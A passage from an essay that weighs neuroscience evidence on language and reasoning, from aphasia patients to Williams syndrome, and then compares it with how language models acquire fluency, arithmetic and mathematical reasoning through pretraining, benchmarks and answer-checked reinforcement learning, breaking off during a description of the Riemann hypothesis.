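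In an interview for Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think*, Evelina Fedorenko, whose MIT laboratory has run many of these experiments, described the language regions as "basically silent" while people think. The 2024 article also lists judgements about the meaning of events among the tasks that leave the language network largely silent. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, complicates that description. Healthy adults saw wordless drawings of likely events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and unlikely ones, such as the reverse. Every part of the language network responded more when they judged whether the event was plausible than when they judged which way the drawing was moving.

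Ivanova and colleagues then gave the drawings to S.A. and P.R., two men who had lost most of their language network. S.A. judged 91% of them correctly and P.R. 85%, compared with 96% for people of similar age. When asked whether a sentence matched a drawing, they scored 61% and 46%, while the comparison group scored 98%. So activity in a brain area during a task doesn't show that the task depends on that area. The language network may be active in healthy people because they describe the scene to themselves out of habit. This experiment weakens the claim that the network is inactive during thought, but strengthens the claim that people can think without it.

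Others have questioned how the language network is defined. In *Redefining language networks* (2024), Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort argue that a map of cortical areas is incomplete without the nerve fibres that connect them, and that language depends on connections reaching beyond the usual regions. In a 2024 comment on a review by Fedorenko's group, Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough point out that electrodes inside the skull have recorded small patches of cortex with different roles and very rapid responses to grammar. fMRI tracks blood flow over several seconds and averages over larger areas, so it could miss a brief contribution from language to reasoning.

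Kean and colleagues accept that last possibility and suggest testing it with recordings inside the brain. Their better reply is that the patients S.A. and G.S. still find the rules, though they have large lesions in the left frontal and temporal lobes and cannot use grammar. This is true however one draws the borders of the network. Brief activity that fMRI misses might help a healthy person reason, but it can hardly be essential if people reason normally after losing the tissue that produces it. The criticisms therefore weaken the claim that language and reasoning are completely separate in the healthy brain much more than the claim that reasoning can continue without grammar.

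Watumull raises a different objection in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing from aesthetics and linguistic theory. He replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how people who have lost most of their language still have new thoughts, such as an unfamiliar rule for rearranging numbers.

### Does worse language mean worse reasoning?

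The evidence from group studies is less clear-cut than the evidence from single cases. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared people with and without aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke. In one test, participants had to sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which mattered. The examiner said only "correct" or "incorrect" and changed the rule without warning. The 46 people with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the six rules, and the 35 without aphasia worked out 4.4. In another test, where participants arranged pictures to tell a story, people with aphasia scored 35% and the others 61%.

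Baldo and colleagues think that people use silent speech to keep track of a problem and direct their own attention, and that losing language therefore makes reasoning harder. They cite experiments in which repeating irrelevant words made healthy people worse at solving problems, while tapping a rhythm had much less effect.

They also describe "Chelsea", who was born deaf in a rural area and had almost no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She learned many words but little grammar, and said things like "The frogs are the boy holding." She was average or better at jigsaw puzzles and copying patterns with blocks, but did poorly at arranging pictures into stories. On a test of visual patterns, she solved all the items that could be completed by eye but only 20% of those that required working out a relation.

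Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas needed for other abilities, so a larger stroke is likely to damage both. The two impairments will therefore tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. The researchers add that the repeated-word experiments often lack a control task of equal difficulty, and that repeating syllables mainly occupies areas for producing speech, not the language network.

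To address the point about neighbouring areas, Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage and compared the picture stories with a task that needs less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing. After the adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly on that task. But in the picture study the average lesion was more than four times as large in the people with aphasia, and no statistical adjustment can be fully trusted with groups that unequal. The comparison between the tasks is also weaker than it looks, because 19% of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired for their age at spotting what was missing, and only 14% at arranging the stories. One would expect the reverse if losing language mainly damaged reasoning.

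Chelsea's case is hard to interpret because she had missed much more than grammar. Her parents had little schooling but scored normally on the tests, which Baldo and colleagues take as evidence that a lack of schooling does not explain her results. But her parents, unlike Chelsea, had learned from what people told them all their lives. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language deprivation harms thinking because it cuts a child off from a major source of information. Chelsea's case fits that explanation as well as it fits Baldo's.

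More recently, *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) also found a link between language and exact number skills. In people who had had a stroke, damage to left frontal and temporal areas was associated with trouble handling exact numbers. That association disappeared after adjusting for the severity of aphasia, so the same damage affected both abilities. This would happen if language supports exact calculation, but also if the two abilities depend on separate, neighbouring brain systems that are damaged together.

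Baldo and colleagues' best argument is that the people in the famous single cases have mainly lost grammar and still understand most individual words. The scores support this. S.A., S.O. and P.R. matched more than 90% of spoken words to the right pictures, although Ivanova and colleagues describe S.A. and P.R. as having "global" aphasia. In the card-sorting study, every patient who had severe trouble understanding words managed at most one rule out of six. So the single cases show that people can reason without grammar and with hardly any speech, but not that they can reason after losing the meanings of words.

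People who lose word meanings might reason badly because they have lost knowledge about objects, not because they have lost language. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, reviews decades of research in which people with aphasia did badly on non-verbal tasks such as colouring a drawing of an object correctly. Gainotti and his colleagues suspected that these failures were linked more to the loss of word meanings than to trouble producing sounds. Someone who no longer knows that a banana is yellow may have trouble both with the word and with any problem that involves the fruit. In that case, the lost knowledge causes both difficulties, rather than one causing the other.

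The researchers disagree about adults less than the titles of their papers suggest. Baldo and colleagues say explicitly that language is helpful to reasoning but not indispensable. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help, as digits and diagrams do, by giving people somewhere to put an intermediate result.

One of Baldo's less prominent findings is more relevant to whether fluency is a sign of thinking. Among all the stroke patients, fluency ratings were not significantly related to performance on either reasoning test, but language comprehension was. Patients who spoke haltingly but understood language fairly well often reasoned well, and the lowest scores came from people who could talk at length.

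### Fluent speech that makes little sense

Many of those people had Wernicke's aphasia, which usually follows damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe. They speak at a normal speed and with normal intonation but use wrong or invented words, so listeners may have no idea what they mean. They also often fail to understand what others say. Each of the five people with Wernicke's aphasia in the card-sorting study worked out at most one rule.

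People with Wernicke's aphasia talk easily and reason badly, but their language is badly damaged too, so they are not examples of intact language without reasoning. *Grammatical parallelism in aphasia revisited* (2021) reports that among 53 stroke patients, those whose speech was fluent but grammatically disordered also had trouble understanding grammar, while those with sparse, halting grammar did not reliably have that trouble. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech can keep its normal pace and melody without making sense. It is not fluent in the fuller sense of being coherent and appropriate, and any judge in a Turing test would notice this within a sentence or two.

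A cleaner case would be someone with intact language and impaired reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues say there are many such cases, and list Down syndrome, Williams syndrome, schizophrenia and brain injuries that disrupt problem solving in people who seem to have full command of language. They give these cases one paragraph, far less than they give to reasoning without language, and not all the examples fit. People with Down syndrome usually have more trouble with grammar than their other abilities would predict, and schizophrenia can make speech disorganised.

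The evidence from brain injuries is more convincing. Damage to the multiple demand network lowers scores on tests of novel problem solving, and if it spares the language network, there is no obvious reason why speech should suffer. But a lower score doesn't mean that a person can't reason. Someone who can no longer organise a week's shopping may still follow a conversation, spot a contradiction and explain why the bus was late.

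Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, was for years the standard example of good language with poor reasoning. From the late 1980s, Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues at the Salk Institute described teenagers with IQs of around 50 who spoke in long, grammatical and often colourful sentences. One could describe an elephant in detail but could not draw a recognisable one.

Later researchers found that the language of people with Williams syndrome was less intact than it sounded. In a 1997 paper, *Language and Williams Syndrome: How Intact Is "Intact"?*, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found, for example, that French speakers with the syndrome did worse than five-year-olds without it at making other words agree with the gender of invented nouns. Jon Brock concluded in a 2007 review that the grammar of people with Williams syndrome is roughly what their non-verbal abilities would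 predict, although they know more words than expected. Many of them are also sociable and talkative, which may have made their language seem better than it was.

Some children with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, chat easily and use adult turns of phrase, but what they say is often irrelevant or empty. Swedish doctors named this "cocktail party syndrome" in 1962. Steven Pinker, in *The Language Instinct* (1994), describes a young woman called Denyse who could not read, write or handle money. She had no bank account or boyfriend, but she talked fluently about sharing a joint account with her boyfriend and complained that the bank had taken money from her side of it, though joint accounts are not divided into sides.

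Denyse is probably the closest human parallel to the worry about fluent machines. Her sentences were well formed and individually plausible, but they did not fit the world or the concept of a joint account. A follow-up question about the account would still expose her confusion, much as Turing expected an oral examination to do. Most people with hydrocephalus do not talk like Denyse. Maureen Dennis and Marcia Barnes also found in 1993 that children with the condition had difficulty with ambiguous sentences, figures of speech and inferences from what they heard, so their problem was partly with using and understanding language.

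Two people became famous because their language seemed so far ahead of their other abilities. Jeni Yamada's book *Laura* (1990) is about one of them, a young woman with an IQ in the low 40s and almost no grasp of numbers. She could say, "He was saying that I lost my battery-powered watch that I loved," which has one clause inside another inside a third. But she also said that "three tickets were gave out by a police last year", and she did poorly on formal tests of understanding complex sentences. Yamada's evidence that grammar can develop further than other abilities is strong, but it doesn't show that Laura's grammar was normal.

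In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli describe Christopher, a man who could not look after himself but could read and translate more than fifteen languages. His scores on non-verbal intelligence tests ranged from 42 to 76, where 100 is average, but he scored 121 on a test of English vocabulary. He thought that a row of beads contained more beads when someone spread it out, a mistake that most children stop making by about age seven.

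Christopher picked up foreign words and endings very fast, but he tended to arrange them in English word order and translated word by word even when the result was nonsense. His English was much better, but his scores on the verbal parts of intelligence tests were also close to average, and those parts include questions about general knowledge and what words have in common. He was about average at some of the things that intelligence tests measure and very bad at others, so his case is not an example of normal language without any ability to think.

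### Which dissociation is better supported

It is well established that adults can reason without grammar or much speech. S.A. could not tell from a sentence who splashed whom, but he did better at pattern problems than nearly everyone his age, and studies of other patients over more than twenty years have found similar results. The evidence does not show whether people could still reason if they also lost word meanings, or whether a child could learn to reason as well without language.

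The evidence for fluent speech without matching reasoning is weaker. In Wernicke's aphasia, the speech makes no sense. In people with Williams syndrome or hydrocephalus, and in Laura and Christopher, closer testing found language problems that casual conversation had hidden. These people do talk better than they reason, but the difference is one of degree. Most children have mastered the grammar of everyday speech by about five, long before they can do long division, so it should not be surprising that an adult with the reasoning of a young child can talk well. Young children also think about what they are saying, for example when they talk about a lost watch.

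Everyone in this literature who converses coherently can also reason to some extent. Easy conversation is almost always a sign that a person can think, but it is not a reliable sign that they can manage a bank account. Inferring thought from conversation also depends on the speaker having a human brain and a human childhood. A language model has had neither, and these cases do not show whether it combines conversation and reasoning in the same way.

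## Can fluent text be produced without mathematical or physical reasoning?

Children learn to talk while dealing with people and objects, whereas a language model begins by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. This gives the model far more practice in grammar than in arithmetic, so it can become fluent long before it can calculate.

In the sentence "The 46 boxes in the warehouse hold 83 bulbs each, so there are 3,818 bulbs in all," almost every word depends on some rule of English. The verb must be "hold", for example, to agree with "boxes" rather than the nearer noun "warehouse". Sentences about dogs, taxes and the weather follow the same rule, so a network that learns it predicts almost all text better. Only the digits of 3,818 depend on multiplication, which few sentences involve.

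### What a wrong number costs in training

During pretraining, the network's penalty depends only on the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody checks whether the total is right. In bits, the penalty is −log₂(*p*), so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit and a probability of 1/100 gives about 6.6 bits.

Suppose a network cannot multiply but has learned what products look like. For 46 × 83 = 3,818, it can get the first digit from the rough size of the numbers and the last from the fact that 6 × 3 ends in 8. If it guesses the middle two digits from the 100 possibilities, the penalty is 6.6 bits. The penalty for guessing between "hold" and "holds" is only 1 bit, but such choices are much more common. If one occurs in every ten words and a product like this in every 10,000, learning verb agreement cuts the average penalty by 0.1 bits per word, while learning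 to multiply cuts it by about 0.0007, roughly 150 times less. These frequencies are illustrative, but real text also contains far more verbs than products.

When the trained model writes such a sentence, it may produce 3,718 or 3,918, and the sentence will read equally well with either number. The wrong total in the sheep problem differed from the right one by a single digit.

OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, shows that the model could write convincing news articles but often got arithmetic wrong. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly 100% of the time, three-digit numbers 80%, four-digit numbers 26% and five-digit numbers 9%. It multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29% of the time. Yet people who tried to tell its news articles from human ones were right only 52% of the time, as Julian Michael notes in *To Dissect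 an Octopus* (2020).

OpenAI's researchers found very few of the three-digit problems in GPT-3's training text, so it had not simply memorised the sums it got right. Many of its errors came from failing to carry a 1, the same mistake as in Turing's sample dialogue. GPT-3 seems to have learned part of a procedure for addition, which became less reliable as the numbers grew.

Models learn some very rare grammar, so rarity alone does not explain why they learn multiplication late. Mahowald and colleagues describe models' sensitivity to the construction in "Surprising though I know it may be", which occurred only 58 times in a collection of seven billion sentences. A model can build a rare construction from parts it has learned from common ones. Multiplication offers fewer such shortcuts because it takes several steps, and a single error makes the answer wrong.

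### What is left after the easy patterns

In his 2020 essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, the blogger Gwern Branwen described the stages a text predictor goes through as it learns and gave rough figures for its average penalty per character at each one.

| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common letters and spaces are | About 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
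| Which words tend to appear together | Under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | About 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| For comparison, a person predicting text | About 0.7 |

Most of the improvement in a language model's predictions comes before its text makes sense. Late in training, even glaring mistakes add very little to its prediction error. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses between "he" and "she" adds 1 bit of error, or 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Branwen estimates that contradictions, such as describing a character as alive and then as dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

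He optimistically concludes from this that a model would have to reason to predict text as well as people do. "The last bits are deepest", he writes, because once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by getting the hard things right, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts. He expects a network to memorise sums at first and to switch to real arithmetic when there are too many to store.

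By this argument, reasoning should improve as prediction error falls, but it is unclear how far the error must fall. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* suggests that most of the abilities people care about may depend on removing the last small amount of prediction error, which might take an absurd amount of extra computing. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) likewise describes models as learning basic, constant correlations first and rarer, more complex ones later, but adds that reinforcement learning changes the situation. Developers could train models directly on problems with checkable answers instead of waiting for prediction to improve that far.

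### Small models and the order of learning

If fluency needs little reasoning, a very small model should be able to write well about simple things. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, tested this by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that three- and four-year-olds usually understand, then training small models on them. Some of these models wrote several fluent paragraphs despite having fewer than 10 million weights, less than 1/40,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Ordinary models with about 125 million weights could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English.

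Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the models' stories as a teacher might. A model had to be larger to keep its sentences consistent with the story than to write them grammatically. These models would not be able to multiply 46 by 83, because the children's stories they learned from contain hardly any arithmetic.

TinyStories is probably the clearest example of fluent prose without mathematical ability, but its models can do some reasoning. As Quanta Magazine points out, a program that writes coherent children's stories has to learn some facts about the world and keep track of characters and events. In one of Eldan and Li's prompts, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother has refused to let her have a dog. A sensible continuation has Lily ask for a cat, and the better models could make simple inferences like this. TinyStories shows that fluent prose on a simple subject needs little reasoning,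 though it may still need some.

Larger models trained on ordinary text learn in a similar order. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested models of eight sizes at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. Formal competence levelled off early, while functional competence, including world knowledge and reasoning, kept developing throughout. The arithmetic of prediction would lead us to expect this order, though some of the difference may come from the tests, because scores on easy grammar questions soon have little room to rise.

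Functional competence can still lag well behind fluency in fully trained models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models short passages in which, for example, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. John either sees the move or is away. The passage ends "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "box" or "basket".

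The models averaged 56% and the best scored 74.5%, while people scored 83% and guessing would give 50%. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Models with ten times as many weights scored about 8 points higher on average. The task requires keeping track of people and objects rather than calculating, and most of these models easily write grammatical English. But they were fairly small by current standards, and the test did not let them work through the story before answering.

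### Mastery of form, patchy function

Mahowald and colleagues reviewed the evidence on form and function in a January 2023 preprint, revised for publication in 2024. They concluded that the best models had nearly human-level formal competence in English but that their functional competence was still patchy.

Their evidence on form includes BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical ("The truck has clearly tipped over") and one not ("The truck has ever tipped over"). A model trained on about as many words as a child might hear chose the grammatical sentence 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Models can also choose the right verb form in nonsense like "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep". They cannot do this just by remembering which words usually go together, because people rarely write about ideas sleeping.

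The review describes models that could add or multiply small numbers but not large ones, invented facts, and gave different answers when someone reworded a question. One example shows a gap between grammar and reasoning about the same sentence. A model handled the grammar of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but when told that the syntax was better, it could fail to infer that the semantics was better too.

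Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence against the fallacy discussed earlier, that anything good at language must be good at thought, and against a second fallacy, that anything bad at thought must be bad at language. Critics commit the second when they say that a model has not really learned English because it cannot do arithmetic or gets facts wrong. Mahowald and colleagues reply that the human language network cannot do arithmetic either, and no one concludes from this that it is bad at language.

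Taken as strict rules, "anything good at language is good at thought" and "anything bad at thought is bad at language" are logically equivalent. Someone who says that fluency proves nothing about a model's intelligence therefore cannot use its mistakes in logic to prove that it has no command of language.

The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of tests. People can easily choose between two short sentences, but few can multiply two large numbers in their heads, so it is not surprising that a model did better at the first task. Mahowald and colleagues also allowed that models might acquire functional competence, noting that text carries a great deal of information about the world and that further training often improved functional abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that such training has since markedly improved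 reasoning, but that models still learn form much more easily than function.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

The evidence so far shows that reasoning comes later than grammar. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the stronger claim that a system can never learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey. Because that intent usually concerns something outside language, they argue, a system that sees only the words cannot learn the relation.

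In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may notice that these words appear in the same contexts as "nails" and "mango", and that B often answered messages about those with praise, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks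 how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

Searle assumed that his room would answer as well as a native speaker and argued that it still would not understand. Bender and Koller instead predict that their octopus will eventually answer badly, so their argument concerns reasoning as well as understanding, and experiments can provide evidence against it.

They tried some of the questions on GPT-2. Its advice about the bear included punching it with a stick and running to the store. In five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. That same year, GPT-3, a much larger model trained in the same way, could answer such questions. Michael reports that Branwen tried several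 of their prompts on it and got correct arithmetic and, after some coaxing, reasonable advice about the bear.

GPT-3 was less reliable on everyday physical questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes a man named Smith asking whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. The model's first answer was that there was nothing to worry about, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". Its answers when asked again included "No, it is not safe" and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" All of these answers are grammatical, but they are inconsistent, whereas anyone who has used stairs would give the same answer each time.

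### Replies to the octopus

Bender and Koller's argument is most convincing as a claim about reference. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, however many messages it had read. But it might still be able to solve problems about coconuts. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman accepts that a system confined to language cannot learn meaning if meaning is a link to something outside language. He points out that we cannot predict from this alone how the system will do on tasks that take place wholly in language.

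The catapult involves both kinds of task. Suppose A asks how far a coconut will fly if it leaves the catapult at 10 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. An octopus that had read a physics textbook could square the speed, divide by 9.8 and answer about 10 metres, ignoring air resistance and the height of the catapult. It would not need to know what a coconut looks like. But if A held up two vines and asked which would make the better rope, the octopus would need to see them or have someone describe them.

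Bender and Koller respond that more text would not help in principle. They argue that an octopus that had not learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. This assumes that the octopus must either memorise replies or understand them. Shieber's calculation about Block's table showed that a machine can be far too small to store its replies, so it must work them out. It could do this with procedures for tasks such as adding numbers or predicting the flight of a coconut.

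Michael adds that the experiments with GPT-2 were unfair in one respect. The model was trained to continue web pages, and a true answer isn't always the likely continuation, since "Three plus five equals" might begin a joke or a scene in a story. One of GPT-2's completions turned into a conversation between Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. A wrong answer may therefore show that the model was doing a different task from the one the tester intended. Michael also defends Bender and Koller against some of their critics, arguing that the bear example was meant to illustrate how a person deals with a new situation, and that repeating standard advice on bears doesn't show that a model can do that.

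Other replies hold that text preserves some of the structure of the world. Words for similar things occur in similar contexts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that networks trained separately on different kinds of data, such as text and images, organise concepts in similar ways. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the idea that such correspondences could let a model represent the world without seeing it. A map without place names still shows which towns are neighbours, even to someone who does not know which country it covers. Such structure could support a good deal of reasoning, but the octopus could not work out from it alone which object is the coconut.

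A recent mathematical result makes part of Bender and Koller's case precise. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how often any system could recover what a speaker means from the words alone. They write M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning into two parts:

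H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context. The second is the additional uncertainty that the context would remove. The larger the total, the lower the limit on how often a system that has only the words can be right. If a shout of "Water!" has three equally likely meanings, the total is log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, and by Cheng and Cotterell's formula a listener who hears only the word can be right at most one time in three. No amount of training on text can raise that limit, but seeing the speaker would probably show which meaning was intended.

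The theorem has little bearing on mathematical reasoning, because a well-written word problem contains everything needed to solve it and so leaves almost no uncertainty for context to remove. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally receives, as part of the context. They note that the most capable models now learn from human feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form.

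Text is still a poor source for facts that are too obvious to write down. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people tend to mention what is new or unusual, and Michael gives the example that "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". Few people have written that it is dangerous to go downstairs backwards with your eyes shut. Such facts are therefore hard in practice, though not impossible, to learn from text, which suggests that everyday physics may be harder to learn this way than textbook physics.

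### Tests meant to catch fluent guessing

Researchers have repeatedly tried to design questions that a model could not answer from word patterns. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. Choosing correctly seems to require knowing how objects fit inside one another.

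In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58% of such questions correctly. Language models reached 64% on a standard set of 273 in 2018 and about 90% in 2019, close to the human score of 92%. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that the wording of 37 of the 273 contained a clue, because one answer went better with the other words in the sentence, as "racing" goes better with a car than with a school bus. The 2018 system got 84% of those right and 61% of the rest.

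Michael recalls a 2015 meeting at which someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." As Michael says, anyone who always reacted this way would never accept any evidence. Morgenstern was partly right, because the clues affected a minority of the questions, but they cannot account for a score of 90%.

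In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. One of their tests used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "the cat" becomes "gur png". Decoding works the same way whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When it failed, it could produce text that was more natural than the real message, so its fluency was misleading.

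In 2024 the researchers repeated the test on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. Training the model to reason had raised both scores a great deal, but it still did better on likely messages. People also read familiar sentences more easily than strange ones, but a careful person could decode either kind with pencil and paper.

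GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024, used a similar approach to test school mathematics. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions from each. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on all of them, while one that had partly memorised the originals should do worse on the new ones.

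Many of the 25 models did worse. Google's small Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, but GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. This is evidence that some models relied on familiar wording or numbers, but very little evidence that the best one did.

A harder variant added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On this variant, GPT-4o's score fell by about 32 percentage points, and the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, fell by about 17.

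Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning logically. That goes further than their results, because they did not give the same problems to people. Schoolchildren also tend to use every number they see. Around 1980, French researchers told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and most pupils calculated one. The kiwi problem shows that a model can reason unreliably, but not that it doesn't reason at all.

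None of these results is a good guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Winograd schemas and ordinary school problems are now too easy to reveal differences between those models, and the figures for the cipher and kiwi problems come from models that are at least two years old. Weaker models still make elementary mistakes in good prose, as the wrong total in the Arabic word problem showed. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Gary Lupyan argues that the study of language will advance faster if researchers accept the claim in his title. The best models' performance on school arithmetic no longer gives much reason to disagree with him.

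## What changed when language models learned to do mathematics?

Training a network to predict text does little to make it multiply correctly, because a wrong digit adds so little to its training error. In 2024 developers began selling models with an extra stage of training that rewards correct answers, regardless of how the text reads. These models also write out long working before they answer.

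### Rewarding right answers

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to work out how many bulbs there are in 46 boxes of 83. Six of them read, "Each of the 46 boxes holds 83 bulbs, so the warehouse contains 3,918 bulbs in total." The other two are less polished: "46 × 80 = 3680. 46 × 3 = 138. Total 3818."

A program compares the final number in each attempt with the known answer, 3,818, and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.25, so the two correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the other six are 0.25 below it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences.

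A person rating the answers might have preferred the polished sentence, unless they did the multiplication. Here it scores lower because its answer is wrong. Over many problems, the model more often uses methods that tend to lead to right answers, such as splitting a multiplication into parts.

Writing out the parts helps because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that answers at once must compute the product in very few steps, while one that has already written 3,680 and 138 can read them back and only needs to add them.

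This kind of reward has two limits. The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. And if all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, because no attempt scored better than the others. The model must therefore already be able to solve a problem occasionally before training can make it reliable.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained this way straight after pretraining, without showing it examples of good answers. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American contest for strong high-school students, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model's written working became much longer, but it was hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the model became slightly worse at solving problems.

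OpenAI's o1 had averaged 74% on the same contest in September 2024, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics and programming, but not in some writing tasks.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Some researchers doubted that the new models were reasoning. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles that could be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. They also wrote out less working as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. Giving them the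 method for solving the puzzle did not help.

Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, listing Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author as a joke. He pointed out that a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, more than the models were allowed to write. When asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one. Lawsen also noticed that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had been marked as failing puzzles that could not be solved. He later said that his reply also contained mistakes.

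The length limit does not explain every failure, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would have fitted. A small error rate could explain those failures. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has only a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 without an error, and at 99% it has almost no chance. Most people who know the method would also make a mistake in a list that long. The Apple experiments showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by writing down every step, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the title implies.

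### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

A month later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the contest requires full proofs, so a model could not succeed by guessing a number.

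The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* had an independent probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, there should be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of about 130. The hypothesis is that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted to, which is 1,000 for a million.

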